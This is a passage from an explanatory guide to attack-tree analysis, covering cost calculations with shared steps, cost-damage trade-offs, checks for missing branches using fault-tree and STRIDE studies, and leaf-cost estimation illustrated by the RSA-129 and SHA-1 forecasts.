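The most direct way to count shared steps correctly is to list the minimal attacks, which are the routes that fail if any step is removed. The analyst adds up the cost of each route separately, counting every leaf once, and picks the cheapest. The office has two minimal attacks. Forging a badge costs $100, and distracting the guard and following an employee in costs $110 in total.

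Lists of routes quickly become too long. If an attack has ten required parts, and there are three ways to do each, the tree has only 30 leaves but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues therefore use a binary decision diagram. This is a set of yes-or-no questions about the leaves, always in the same order, which ends as soon as the answers settle whether the attack succeeds. For the office it has three questions:

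1. Does the intruder forge a badge? If yes, the attack succeeds, at a cost of $100. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does the intruder distract the guard? If no, the attack fails. If yes, add $30 and go to question 3.
3. Does the intruder follow an employee in? If no, the attack fails. If yes, add $80, and the attack succeeds.

The cheapest attack is the cheapest path through the questions that ends in success. No path includes the same question twice, so the badge can't be counted twice. In a larger diagram, many paths lead to the same question, but the program only has to work out the cheapest way onward from there once, so it can be much faster than going through a list.

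The same diagram can give the second- and third-cheapest routes, which help in choosing countermeasures. In the backup example, the second-cheapest route costs $9,000, so improving the office or the laptops alone cannot raise the cost at the root above that.

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg propose a different remedy, which still works up the tree but carries several costs instead of one. For the turnstile and the door, it records the lowest cost of every combination: $0 for passing neither, $30 for the turnstile alone, $80 for the door alone and $100 for both. The AND node above requires both, so its cost is $100. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional node that the calculation has to track at the same time. They leave ways to keep that number small to later work.

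Some quantities need no correction for shared steps. If a forged badge requires skill level 4, a node that takes the largest value gets 4 however many times the badge appears. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that, even with shared steps, the simple upward calculation correctly gives the lowest skill an attacker needs, and the shortest attack time when all steps can happen at once. The calculation is also correct for the "possible" and "impossible" marks in Schneier's safe example.

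### How hard the calculation can get

No known method is fast for every tree with shared steps. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that even finding the successful attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also solve a large family of famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Their proof starts from one of these problems, satisfiability. The task is to set on-off switches so that they meet a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". In the matching attack tree, each switch has two leaves, "on" and "off", and the root requires at least one leaf for every switch and at least one that meets each condition. With 50 switches, an attack needs at least 50 leaves. An attack with exactly 50 has one leaf per switch, so it exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The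 difficulty comes from sharing, because the leaves that set the switches are also the ones that meet the conditions.

This result concerns the worst case. Decision diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of leaves, but according to Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, they are usually compact in practice. Their size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and programs use rules of thumb to find a good order.

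An analyst can also calculate the value of part of the tree separately, if that part connects to the rest only through its top node, and then treat that node as a leaf. Schneier suggests that someone who reuses a finished tree, such as the one for PGP, needs only the value of its root. This is true if the reused tree shares no steps with the rest of the larger one. But if an attacker needs to read a PGP message and also steal a Windows password, and one keyboard sniffer would do both, adding the two root values counts the sniffer twice.

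### Cost against damage

The cheapest attack may do little harm, and a company may care more about how much damage an attacker with a given budget could do. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, use a factory as an example. An attacker can stop production with a cyberattack, or by forcing a door and placing a bomb that destroys the production robot. The cyberattack costs 1 unit, forcing the door 2 and the bomb 3. Stopping production does $200,000 of damage, destroying the robot $100,000 and breaking the door $10,000.

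| Attack | Cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 |
| Force the door | 2 | $10,000 |
| Cyberattack and force the door | 3 | $210,000 |
| Force the door and place the bomb | 5 | $310,000 |
| All three | 6 | $310,000 |

An attacker who wants to do damage has no reason to only force the door, because the cyberattack is cheaper and does more harm. There is also no reason to do all three, because the last unit of cost adds no damage. The other four rows form a trade-off curve, called a Pareto front. It shows the most damage an attacker could do on any given budget, and the least that any given level of damage would cost.

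The upward calculation must be changed to produce this curve. Placing the bomb costs 3 units and does no damage by itself, so a program that discarded every step that costs more than another option without doing more damage would discard the bomb and never find the $310,000 attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga therefore record each partial attack's cost, its damage so far and whether it reaches the node in question. The program then keeps the bomb because placing it reaches a node that doing nothing doesn't reach.

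The basic question is whether any attack within a given budget does at least a given amount of damage. Even for a tree without shared steps, this question is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is easy to check. It is hard because it includes the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag with the most valuable objects without exceeding a weight limit. Each object becomes a leaf, with its weight as the cost and its value as the damage.

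Choosing the steps that do the most damage per dollar may not do the most damage overall. Suppose the attacker has $10,000. One step costs $6,000 and does $70,000 of damage, and two others cost $5,000 each and do $50,000 each. The first does the most damage per dollar, but it leaves too little money for either of the others. Buying the other two instead does $100,000 of damage.

The curve can also have a huge number of points. If the leaves have costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each does damage equal to its cost, every combination of leaves is a point on the curve. Twenty such leaves give more than a million points, and no algorithm can list them all quickly. Real trees are usually easier to compute. In experiments by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, which included published trees for a data server and for a wildlife-tracking sensor in a giant panda reserve, their method for trees without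 shared steps cut the computing time from hours to less than a tenth of a second.

Steps that may fail change which attacks are worth making. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga give the cyberattack a 0.2 chance of success, the bomb 0.4 and the door 0.9, and assume that the attacker pays for everything in advance. The cyberattack does $40,000 of damage on average, and the door and the bomb together do $117,000. Doing all three does $142,600 on average, so it is now on the curve. The cyberattack added nothing to the bomb when every step was sure to work, but now it can stop production if the bomb fails.

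### Cases without a general method

The 2022 algorithms cover trees with shared steps and trees whose steps must happen in a fixed order, but not trees with both features. They added methods for finding trade-off curves and ranking the best few attacks in ordered trees without shared steps, which were still open problems in the earlier version of that work, *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021).

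The remaining gap matters less than it may seem. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (2021) notes that for many quantities, including cost, probability and skill, an ordered AND node behaves like an ordinary one. For example, disabling an alarm and opening a safe has the same total cost whether the burglar must disable the alarm first or can do the two steps in either order. The exception is when two branches require opposite orders, because the attacker may not be able to complete both.

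The order of steps matters most for time. The same work turns the search for the fastest attack into a set of linear equations and inequalities, which existing software can solve. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* counts four definitions of "fastest attack" for ordered trees that give different answers even on small examples, so times from two different tools may not be comparable. No general method for ordered trees with shared steps seems to have appeared since 2022.

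The 2023 methods for cost-damage analysis can handle shared steps or uncertain steps, but not both in the same tree. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) partly closes this gap. Its method calculates a curve of cost against the chance of success, for trees that contain both attacks and accidental failures. To include an attack step that may fail, the analyst replaces it with an AND node that combines a chance event with a step that always works once the attacker has paid for it. The program then builds a decision diagram in which the attacker chooses some of the answers and chance determines the others.

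If all the damage comes from reaching the root, the expected damage is the chance of success multiplied by that damage, which closes the gap for these trees. The factory's tree isn't one of them, because a broken door costs money even if production continues.

The same work shows how much an attacker's spending can depend on what they know before acting. In its example, the attacker succeeds by disabling either of two components. Each component stops working only if it has a random fault, with probability 0.5, and the attacker also spends 10 units on attacking it. An attacker who has to choose in advance gets a 0.5 chance of success for 10 units or a 0.75 chance for 20. An attacker who can first see which components have faults gets the 0.75 chance for at most 10 units, and for 7.5 on average. An analyst who is unsure what the attacker can observe should calculate both cases.

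Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also applies the method to an oil pipeline, with the attacker's time as the cost. Only four strategies lie on the curve:

| Attacker's time | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 346 | 0.004 |
| 541 | 0.0538 |
| 546 | 1 |

The first row is the chance of an accidental leak within a year. Nearly all of the increase comes in the last five units of time, so only an attacker with a strict time limit would stop at 541. The last row shows certainty because every attack step in the model works once the attacker has spent the time, so it isn't a forecast for a real pipeline.

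All these methods start from exact leaf values, which analysts rarely have. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) gives a fast way to calculate with imprecise values, but only for trees without shared steps. The section "Estimating what each step costs" covers where the values come from and how wrong they can be.

### Different attackers need different values

The figures in the backup example apply to one kind of attacker, a local burglar. A gang in another country may have no way to enter the office at all. The analyst can give an impossible step an infinite cost, and the rules still work, since a sum that includes it is infinite and an OR node will take any cheaper entry instead. An employee of the company can walk into the office for nothing. If everything else stays the same, the results are:

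| Attacker | Cost of entering the office | Root | Root with better locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local burglar | $2,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Gang abroad | Impossible | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Employee | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The locks help only against the burglar, because the gang would not have used the door anyway and the employee has a key. A company that calculated the tree only for a burglar would overestimate how much the locks had improved its security.

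Using one tree for all attackers, and giving every leaf the lowest cost that any of them would face, can produce attacks that nobody is able to carry out. Suppose an employee who knows the administrator could trick him into giving up his login for $200, and a specialist gang could get past the second login check for $1,000. The combined tree would show a $1,200 attack, although the employee can't pass the check for $1,000 and the gang doesn't know the administrator. They could work together, but the tree should then include a step for the cost of finding each other and sharing the proceeds. The combined tree still gives a quick lower limit, since the true cost for any single attacker can't be below it.

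Attackers also differ in what they are willing to do, so Schneier suggests adding conditions to the search, for example by looking for the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment or the cheapest one with a low risk. For a yes-or-no condition, the analyst should remove the leaves that fail it before calculating. Otherwise, the calculation may return an attack that needs special equipment, without showing what the cheapest attack without it would cost. *ATM* (2023) presents a formal language for such questions, covering quantities such as cost, probability and skill.

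Schneier's list of possible searches also includes "the cheapest attack with the highest probability of success". Often no such attack exists, because the cheapest attack isn't the most likely to succeed. The analyst must then set a limit on cost or probability, such as a budget of $10,000, or calculate the whole trade-off curve. The relevant point on that curve depends on how much money the attacker has and what they hope to gain. For a safe containing $100,000, Schneier suggests ignoring every attack that costs more than that. This is reasonable unless the thief expects to find something else in the safe.

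## Checking for what the tree leaves out

An attack tree can leave out a route that would work (a missing branch) or a step that a listed route needs (a missing requirement). The first omission makes the risk look too low and the second makes it look too high, and an analyst needs different checks to find them.

### Missing branches and missing requirements

In the backup example from the section "Working out the cheapest or likeliest route", the cheapest attack is to enter the office for $2,000 and take an unlocked laptop for $3,000, a total of $5,000. Suppose the company once threw away a drive with an unencrypted copy of the backup, and a used-equipment dealer is selling it for $500. Adding this route to the tree lowers the root's cost to $500. A new entry below an OR node can only lower the node's cost or leave it unchanged.

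Suppose instead that the tree includes every route but misses a step in the laptop route. The laptop's files open only with a second key, which costs $30,000 to get, so that route now costs $35,000. Adding a step under an AND node can't lower the node's cost. The root's cost rises only to $9,000, because the attacker can still log in as the administrator. It would rise to $35,000 only if every route needed the second key.

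| What the tree leaves out | True cost at the root |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $5,000 |
| A discarded drive, on sale for $500 | $500 |
| Some other route, costing $12,000 | $5,000 |
| A second key for the laptop route, costing $30,000 | $9,000 |
| The same key for every route | $35,000 |

The same is true of probabilities. Leaving out a branch can only make the tree understate an attack's chance of success, and leaving out a requirement can only make the tree overstate it. A tree with both kinds of gap could be wrong in either direction.

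As a company gets better at defending the routes it knows about, its security depends more on the routes it has missed. Adding the $12,000 route in the table doesn't change the root now. But if the company fits better locks and strengthens the second login check, a tree without that route will show that the cheapest attack costs $18,000, when it really costs $12,000.

Trying out a route can reveal a missing requirement, because the attempt stalls at the step that nobody listed, but it doesn't reveal a missing branch. A successful trial also sets an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, however incomplete the tree is. If a tester reads the backup for $5,000, the cheapest attack costs at most $5,000, though no trial can rule out a cheaper one.

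### The car that wouldn't start

Missing branches are hard to notice because people judge a tree by what is in it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment on this that the three had published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start and delay its driver by at least a minute.

One group of students saw the full tree, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". A second group saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. Everyone read in the instructions that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 delays came from each branch they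 could see.

Students who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" a share of 0.078 and gave starting, ignition and mischief a combined share of 0.39. Students who couldn't see those three branches should therefore have given "all other problems" 0.468, six times as much, but they gave it only about twice as much. They assigned most of the missing 0.39 to the battery, fuel and engine branches, although nothing had made those problems more common.

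A second study had the same result, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An incomplete tree can therefore distort the estimate of total risk as well as the share of risk assigned to each branch.

When the researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. A review by experts may therefore not reveal what a tree leaves out. Dubé-Rioux and Russo reported the same kind of bias among managers in 1988, and examined a remedy in which people generate more causes before estimating.

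Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the bias:

- Availability: people don't think of the causes that the tree omits.
- Ambiguity: a cause could belong to more than one branch, so people count it under a branch that is still there. Without a starting branch, for example, a corroded cable to the starter motor might count as a battery problem.
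- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed how people came up with causes and sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it where causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the bias. Warning readers that a tree may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to help much, and the students in the original experiment had already received such a warning.

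The amount of detail in the tree made little difference. Slovic and colleagues report that mentioning a branch was enough for people to estimate accurately how troublesome it would look when fully drawn. An analyst short of time should therefore add a one-line branch for disposal before breaking the burglary branch into smaller steps. But people attributed about 30 percent more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. So a tree can make burglary look more important than bribery just because its author knew more about burglary and split it into more branches.

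These experiments concerned accidental failures and tested how people read a tree that someone else had drawn. An omission is worse when there is an attacker, who may look for the route that the tree leaves out (discussed in "Allowing for an attacker who chooses the route").

### How much threat modelers miss

Studies of STRIDE give some idea of how much people miss when they make the list themselves. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analyzed a system for producing and selling a newspaper publisher's digital editions. They had three lectures, a supervised lab session and about ten days for the work, and each team spent about 25 hours on it.

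On average, 81 percent of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), but a team found only 36 percent of the threats on a full list (recall). Most teams fell below the average recall. One team found 53 of 55 threats and another found 38 of 60, but the other eight found between 13 and 37 percent.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analyzed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31, but only one expert marked these reports, compared with two in the earlier years.

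To calculate recall, the researchers built a full list of threats from the catalog of 12 threat trees that came with STRIDE. Two of them decided which leaves of the catalog applied to the publishing system, assuming, for example, unencrypted connections and no login checks. They counted a threat as overlooked if a team gave no example of that leaf anywhere in the system, so a team that reported eavesdropping on one data flow didn't have to repeat it for the others. Without this allowance, the full list would have averaged 214 threats per team.

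The students were using the same catalog, so they missed nearly two-thirds of the applicable threats even with a checklist that contained them. A threat outside the catalog could never count as overlooked, and it couldn't count as correct either, because the researchers required every correct threat to match a leaf of the catalog. A team that reported a real attack missing from the catalog would have lowered its precision. The study therefore shows how well people work through a known list, and the students may have found an even smaller share of all possible attacks.

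Scandariato and colleagues looked for a pattern in the threats the teams missed. In the two categories with the most overlooked threats, information disclosure and denial of service, they found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. They had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. The catalog has up to 20 leaves for denial of service alone.

The students did not seem to realize how much they had missed. They rated the difficulty of finding threats as normal, and teams that rated it harder tended to find more. Teams that spent more time did not find a detectably larger number of correct threats. Professionals might do better, but these students had more training than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners had two hours or less.

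Two later experiments compared STRIDE-per-element with STRIDE-per-interaction. The first, *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), had 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated it with 45 students, mostly working in pairs, who analyzed a system for monitoring a home. Average precision was much lower than in the newspaper study:

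| Experiment | Per element | Per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 2022 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision between the variants. The 2018 experiment found a significant difference in recall, which the replication didn't measure.

Precision was low in 2022 partly because Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as incorrect if it had no description or no stated assumption, even if it was in the right place. They attribute the many incorrect threats to teams that left these out, including one with 7 correct and 63 incorrect threats. But excluding that team raises its group's average precision by only about 0.03, so the other teams were also often wrong. The earlier industrial study of vehicle software excluded vague entries from its precision figures, so precision from different studies isn't directly comparable.

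For someone judging a tree, recall matters more than precision, because a reader can check the listed threats but not the missing ones. Outside an experiment, no full list of threats exists to measure recall against. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) note that threat analysis lacks a "definition-of-done", and that practitioners often waste time rechecking the material to assure themselves that they haven't missed anything important.

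### What no list of routes can prove

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. If nobody has broken in, perhaps nobody has found the weakness yet. Likewise, one working route outside an attack tree refutes the claim that blocking the listed routes is enough, but ten years without a successful attack don't prove it.

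The asymmetry exists only when a prediction has no deadline. "Someone will read this backup" can never be proved false, because the attack may still come, but it could be if it ended with "by the end of the year." Answering Schneier's question "Secure for how long?" therefore makes a claim easier to test, though the result comes too late to help decide how much to spend on protection.

Herley's main argument is that no observation can refute a claim that a defense is necessary. To refute the claim that every short password is insecure, for example, someone would have to show that a particular short password is secure, which observation can't do. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that doesn't refute the claim. New information can therefore add to the list of necessary defenses but can't remove any from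 it.

Treating a sufficient precaution as a necessary one can have absurd results. For example, using a different password for every account is enough to stop a break-in at one account from affecting the others. But if people treat this as necessary, someone with 100 accounts and random passwords of moderate strength has to remember as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Attack trees can grow in the same one-sided way. Analysts can add a branch after any check, but they can never justify removing one by the absence of attacks. Herley's partial answer is to state when a defense should make an observable difference. Similarly, an analyst can write next to each branch what test would justify marking it as impossible. For the branch on discarded drives, the company could buy back twenty of them and see whether anyone can read them. If no one can, it could mark the branch as impossible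 until it changes its equipment disposal firm.

A commenter on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objected that security is a matter of degree, so one can still say how secure something is compared with something else. Herley's paper describes how such comparisons can also escape refutation. Suppose that people who use a defense suffer as many break-ins as people who don't. Its supporters can reply that it is a backup, like a lifeboat, and the main defense never failed, that the attackers found a cheaper route, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the figures. Attack trees seem to suit comparisons because they give a cost instead of a verdict, but they have the same problem. A company can calculate that better locks raise the cost at the root from $5,000 to $9,000, but this is a poor guide to future break-ins if someone is selling a backup copy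 of the data for $500 and the tree omits that route.

Others accept the asymmetry but don't find it discouraging. *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) compares security with the physicist Richard Feynman's account of science, in which experiments can prove a theory wrong but never right. It concludes that every security claim has a lifetime, as every cryptographic key does. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. For an attack tree, this would mean using each successful attack to find the fault in the analysis as well as in the system. If the attacker bought a discarded drive, the analyst should add that route and then ask why nobody had considered disposal.

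*Practicing a Science of Security* rejects the idea that falsification is the right test of evidence, calling it simplistic and based on an outdated view of science. This seems the most useful reply for someone judging a tree. Herley is right that nobody can prove a tree complete. But a tree that ten capable people have tried and failed to extend still deserves more trust than one that nobody has checked, and how much more depends on how well they searched.

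### Ways to find what is missing

#### A second reader

A second reader should list threats before seeing the tree, because the car experiments show that an incomplete tree makes people underrate what it omits. The two lists can then be combined into one tree. If two teams each independently found 36 percent of the threats, together they would find 59 percent (1 − 0.64²), and three teams would find 74 percent. Real teams will gain less, because some threats are hard for everyone to see. But Scandariato and colleagues found no threat that their teams consistently forgot, which suggests that another team would find some threats the first missed.

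The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both readers missed. Suppose one reader lists 20 real threats and the other lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's threats. If the second reader also found half of all the threats, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are still missing. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. For threats, the estimate will usually be too low, because both readers tend to find the easy ones.

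#### A different starting point

Reviewing a system again with a different method can expose whole areas that the first method missed. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues asked the teams to write security requirements for login and access rights, both before and after using STRIDE. Before using it, every team neglected the login requirements and assumed that some kind of login existed. None of their access rules covered deleting information. After using STRIDE, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and ways for customers to check that they had reached the real system. This was an informal comparison of four teams, and the second attempt may have benefited from practice.

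Two methods can also lead people to different threats. In their original comparison of STRIDE with eSTRIDE, the variant that begins with the most valuable assets, Tuma and colleagues found that the STRIDE team reported more threats of medium and low priority. They later extended the comparison to two industrial case studies, where people found threats at the same rate with either method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. A company with time for only one method has reason to start with the assets, but an easy route into a system may run through something that nobody considered valuable.

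#### Past incidents

The analyst should draw the tree first and then compare it with real incidents at similar organizations. An incident that doesn't fit any route shows that the tree is missing a branch, and one that took more steps than the matching route may show that the route is missing a requirement.

A systematic collection of incidents is a better source than memory. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that printed about three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. People's estimates of how often different causes killed showed a similar bias. An analyst who works from memory will probably list the attacks that made the news.

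Past incidents can also make people complacent. Slovic and colleagues cite research showing that people living on flood plains treated the largest recent flood as an upper limit on what could happen. A company that has only lost data through stolen passwords could make the same mistake.

#### Attack exercises

In an attack exercise, testers try to break into the system with its owner's permission. What they can find depends on their instructions. Testers who follow a route listed in the tree will find requirements that the tree left out of that route. To find missing branches, testers need to be given only the goal and left free to choose their own route. It also helps if they haven't seen the tree.

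Of these checks, only an exercise can show that a route works. If the testers fail, the company learns only that these people didn't get in with the time, money and methods they had. The rules of most exercises would forbid bribing the administrator or threatening his family, so those branches would go untested. The company should record the result together with a list of what the rules excluded.

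#### An "other" branch

Adding a branch for "any other way" reminds readers that the tree is incomplete, but it isn't enough by itself. The car trees had such a branch, and people still gave it too little weight. The value assigned to this branch has to come from outside the tree.

Past incidents can help estimate the share that belongs under "other". If 6 of 20 incidents don't fit any branch of a tree drawn without looking at them, "other" should start at about 30 percent of incidents. The overall failure rate of similar systems also helps, because it includes causes that nobody listed. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled, although engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for new dams. An engineer who adds up the known causes of failure for a new dam and gets one in a million should have to explain why this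 dam is so much safer than the others.

The "other" branch matters most when the calculated probability is very small. Slovic and colleagues quote the nuclear critic John Holdren, who argued that a reactor's safety analysis is likely enough to contain a serious error that the tiny accident probabilities it produces are meaningless. Suppose a tree gives an attack a one-in-a-million chance of success. If there is a 1 percent chance that the analyst missed a route, and such a route would work one time in a hundred, the possible omission adds 1 in 10,000 to the attack's chance of success. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, so further work on the listed branches would hardly change the total.

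In an attack tree that tracks costs, the "other" branch needs an estimate of what an attacker would have to spend to find and use an unlisted route. If nobody can estimate this, the analyst should describe the cost at the root as that of the cheapest known attack.

### Signs that a tree is too thin

Several things suggest that a tree is missing branches:

- Someone who hasn't seen the tree soon names a workable route that isn't in it, especially one cheaper than the root.
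- A goal has only one entry below it, and nobody can say why there is no other way to reach it.
- Every branch leads to a defense that the company already has. The author may have started from the list of defenses instead of the attacker's goal.
- No branch involves employees, suppliers or discarded equipment.
- The threats are concentrated in a few categories.

The last sign is weaker than the others. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, note that the threats experts find tend to be spread more evenly across the STRIDE categories, while novices report many cases of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. But STRIDE calls for more checks in those three categories. A list weighted toward them is a reason to look again at spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege, though some systems have few such threats.

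Telling the route as a story, from the attacker's first action to the goal, makes missing requirements easier to find. In the backup example, the burglar has to know which laptop to take, reach it before it locks itself, and copy the files before anyone notices it is gone. If the story keeps needing steps that aren't in the tree, the tree's cost estimates are probably too low. Vague verbs also suggest missing steps, since "compromise the server" may stand for five steps, any of which could fail.

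The length of a tree is weak evidence of whether it is complete, and a long one can alarm people for no good reason. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who argues that burying nuclear waste in a salt bed is safe by going through all the ways the waste could escape and explaining why each is improbable. The audience may conclude only that more can go wrong than they had thought. An analyst who has added twenty branches should therefore show whether any of them lowers the cost at the root.

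## Estimating what each step costs

In the backup example, it cost $2,000 to enter the office and $8,000 to pass the second login check. Those figures were invented. For a real system, an analyst has to estimate them, mainly from market prices, tests, past incidents and expert judgment, and the result at the root can't be more reliable than these estimates.

### Where leaf values come from

If the attacker needs something that people openly buy or rent, its market price is a good first estimate. If guessing the backup's passphrase would take a million hours on a rented computer, at 5 cents an hour, that leaf costs $50,000. An honest customer would pay that much, but a gang that already controls thousands of hijacked computers can make the same guesses for almost nothing.

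For other steps, the company can run a test by hiring people to enter the office or trick the administrator with a fake login page, and recording what they spend. As in an attack exercise, a successful attempt is better evidence than a failed one.

Past incidents help estimate the cost of steps that a company can't test, such as bribery. Court records may show how much employees of similar companies accepted, but they cover only people who got caught. Undiscovered bribes may have been larger or smaller.

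Expert judgment fills the remaining gaps, and there are usually many. Even organizations that specialize in testing depend on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, keeps a set of hacking tasks for AI models and gives each one the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. For the six longest tasks it has only a few timings. Attack trees tend to have the same weakness, because the most expensive steps are the ones that nobody has tried. A reader should be able to see which leaves come from a measurement and which from somebody's opinion. (The section "Modeling and testing AI-assisted cyberattacks" covers how researchers collect experts' opinions on what AI adds.)

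Cost estimates can rarely be checked later, because most attacks in a tree never happen or happen in secret. Codebreaking is an exception, because people publish estimates of what an attack would cost, and years later somebody carries it out and publishes the actual cost.

### RSA-129

Anyone who can split a certain large number into its two prime factors can read a message encrypted with RSA. In August 1977, *Scientific American* printed an encrypted message and its 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129, and RSA's inventors offered $100 to the first person to read the message. One of the inventors, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years.

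Nobody factored RSA-129 until April 1994, when Atkins, Graff and colleagues did so with the help of about 600 volunteers. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* describes how they did it, and its title is the decoded message.

Rivest had assumed a computer that took a billionth of a second to multiply two 125-digit numbers and find the remainder after dividing by a third number. In 40 quadrillion years it would do about 1.3 × 10³³ of these multiplications. Atkins and colleagues couldn't work out why Rivest thought so many were necessary, and he didn't remember. The fastest method with a published analysis at the time, Pollard's rho method, needs about 4√p multiplications to find a prime factor p. For a 63-digit factor that is at most 1.3 × 10³², exactly a tenth as many. Rivest may therefore have miscounted the zeros, in which case his answer should have been 4 quadrillion years.

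An error of that size is tiny compared with the effect of better algorithms. Atkins and colleagues calculated what Rivest's imaginary computer could do with the elliptic curve method, invented after 1977. It would have a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 after 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which would take about two months. This is 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate, or 24 quadrillion times if he did miscount. Both calculations assume the same computer, so the improvement comes entirely from mathematics.

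Rivest's estimate assumed a computer far faster than a good workstation in 1994, so faster computers explain none of its error. Atkins and colleagues rated his hypothetical computer at 3 million mips (millions of instructions per second), while the workstation ran at 35 mips.

The factoring job could be finished in 1994 because volunteers shared the computation. With the quadratic sieve, the algorithm the team chose, one workstation would have needed about 120 years. The volunteers ran the program on more than 1,600 machines, mostly at night and on weekends, and one company got it working on a couple of fax machines. They collected enough data in less than 220 days, and a parallel computer completed the main remaining calculation in 45 hours. Because the volunteers gave their computer time for free, a leaf value based on rental prices would have overstated what the organizers had to pay.

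Rivest's figure was a reasonable estimate of how long factoring would take with the methods of 1977. The mistake was to treat it as a forecast. The inventors were confident that nobody would ever recover the message, but the figure was out of date within about a year. Their own 1978 paper used the running time of a newer algorithm, which gave a much lower estimate.

Predictions were close when the algorithm stayed the same and the numbers being factored grew only a little. Factoring a 116-digit number with the quadratic sieve had taken about 400 mips years, where one mips year is the work a 1-mips computer does in a year. From this, an earlier team predicted that a 120-digit number would take 950 mips years, and it took 825. A similar extrapolation predicted 4,200 for RSA-129, which took between 4,000 and 6,000.

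Atkins and colleagues declined to make a firm prediction for the 512-bit keys that many people then used, because the last prediction had turned out so badly. But they did say that an organization willing to spend a few million dollars and wait a few months could break such a key. This is more useful to a defender than a number of years, because the defender can consider whether real attackers have that budget.

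### SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Many digital signatures cover only the file's fingerprint. If a forger can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the harmless file will also be valid for the harmful one.

Schneier (2012), in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, published a calculation by Jesse Walker of Intel, which went like this:

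1. The best known attack needs 2⁶⁰ SHA-1 operations. At 2¹⁴ processor cycles each, that makes 2⁷⁴ cycles.
2. A server delivers 2⁶¹ cycles a year, so the attack takes 2¹³, or 8,192, server years.
3. Amazon rents out a server for about $350 a year, so the attack costs about $2.77 million.
4. Servers double in power every 18 months while the rent stays the same, so the cost falls to a quarter every three years.

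This gave an estimated cost per collision of $700,000 for 2015, $173,000 for 2018 and $43,000 for 2021. Walker noted that he had left out graphics cards, custom hardware and better attacks, all of which would make a collision cheaper.

Three years later, researchers had better attacks and could run them on graphics cards. Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away* reports that in October 2015 Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin broke the main component of SHA-1 in about ten days on 64 graphics cards. They projected that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000. The first full collision appeared in February 2017. Renting graphics cards for the larger of its two phases would have cost about $560,000 at Amazon's list price, or $110,000 for someone willing to wait for cheap spare capacity. By January 2020, Leurent and Peyrin put the cost of a collision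 at $11,000, according to Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020).

The table compares these figures with Walker's. His values for 2017 and 2020 come from applying his rule to years that he didn't list.

| Year | Walker's projection from 2012 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 |
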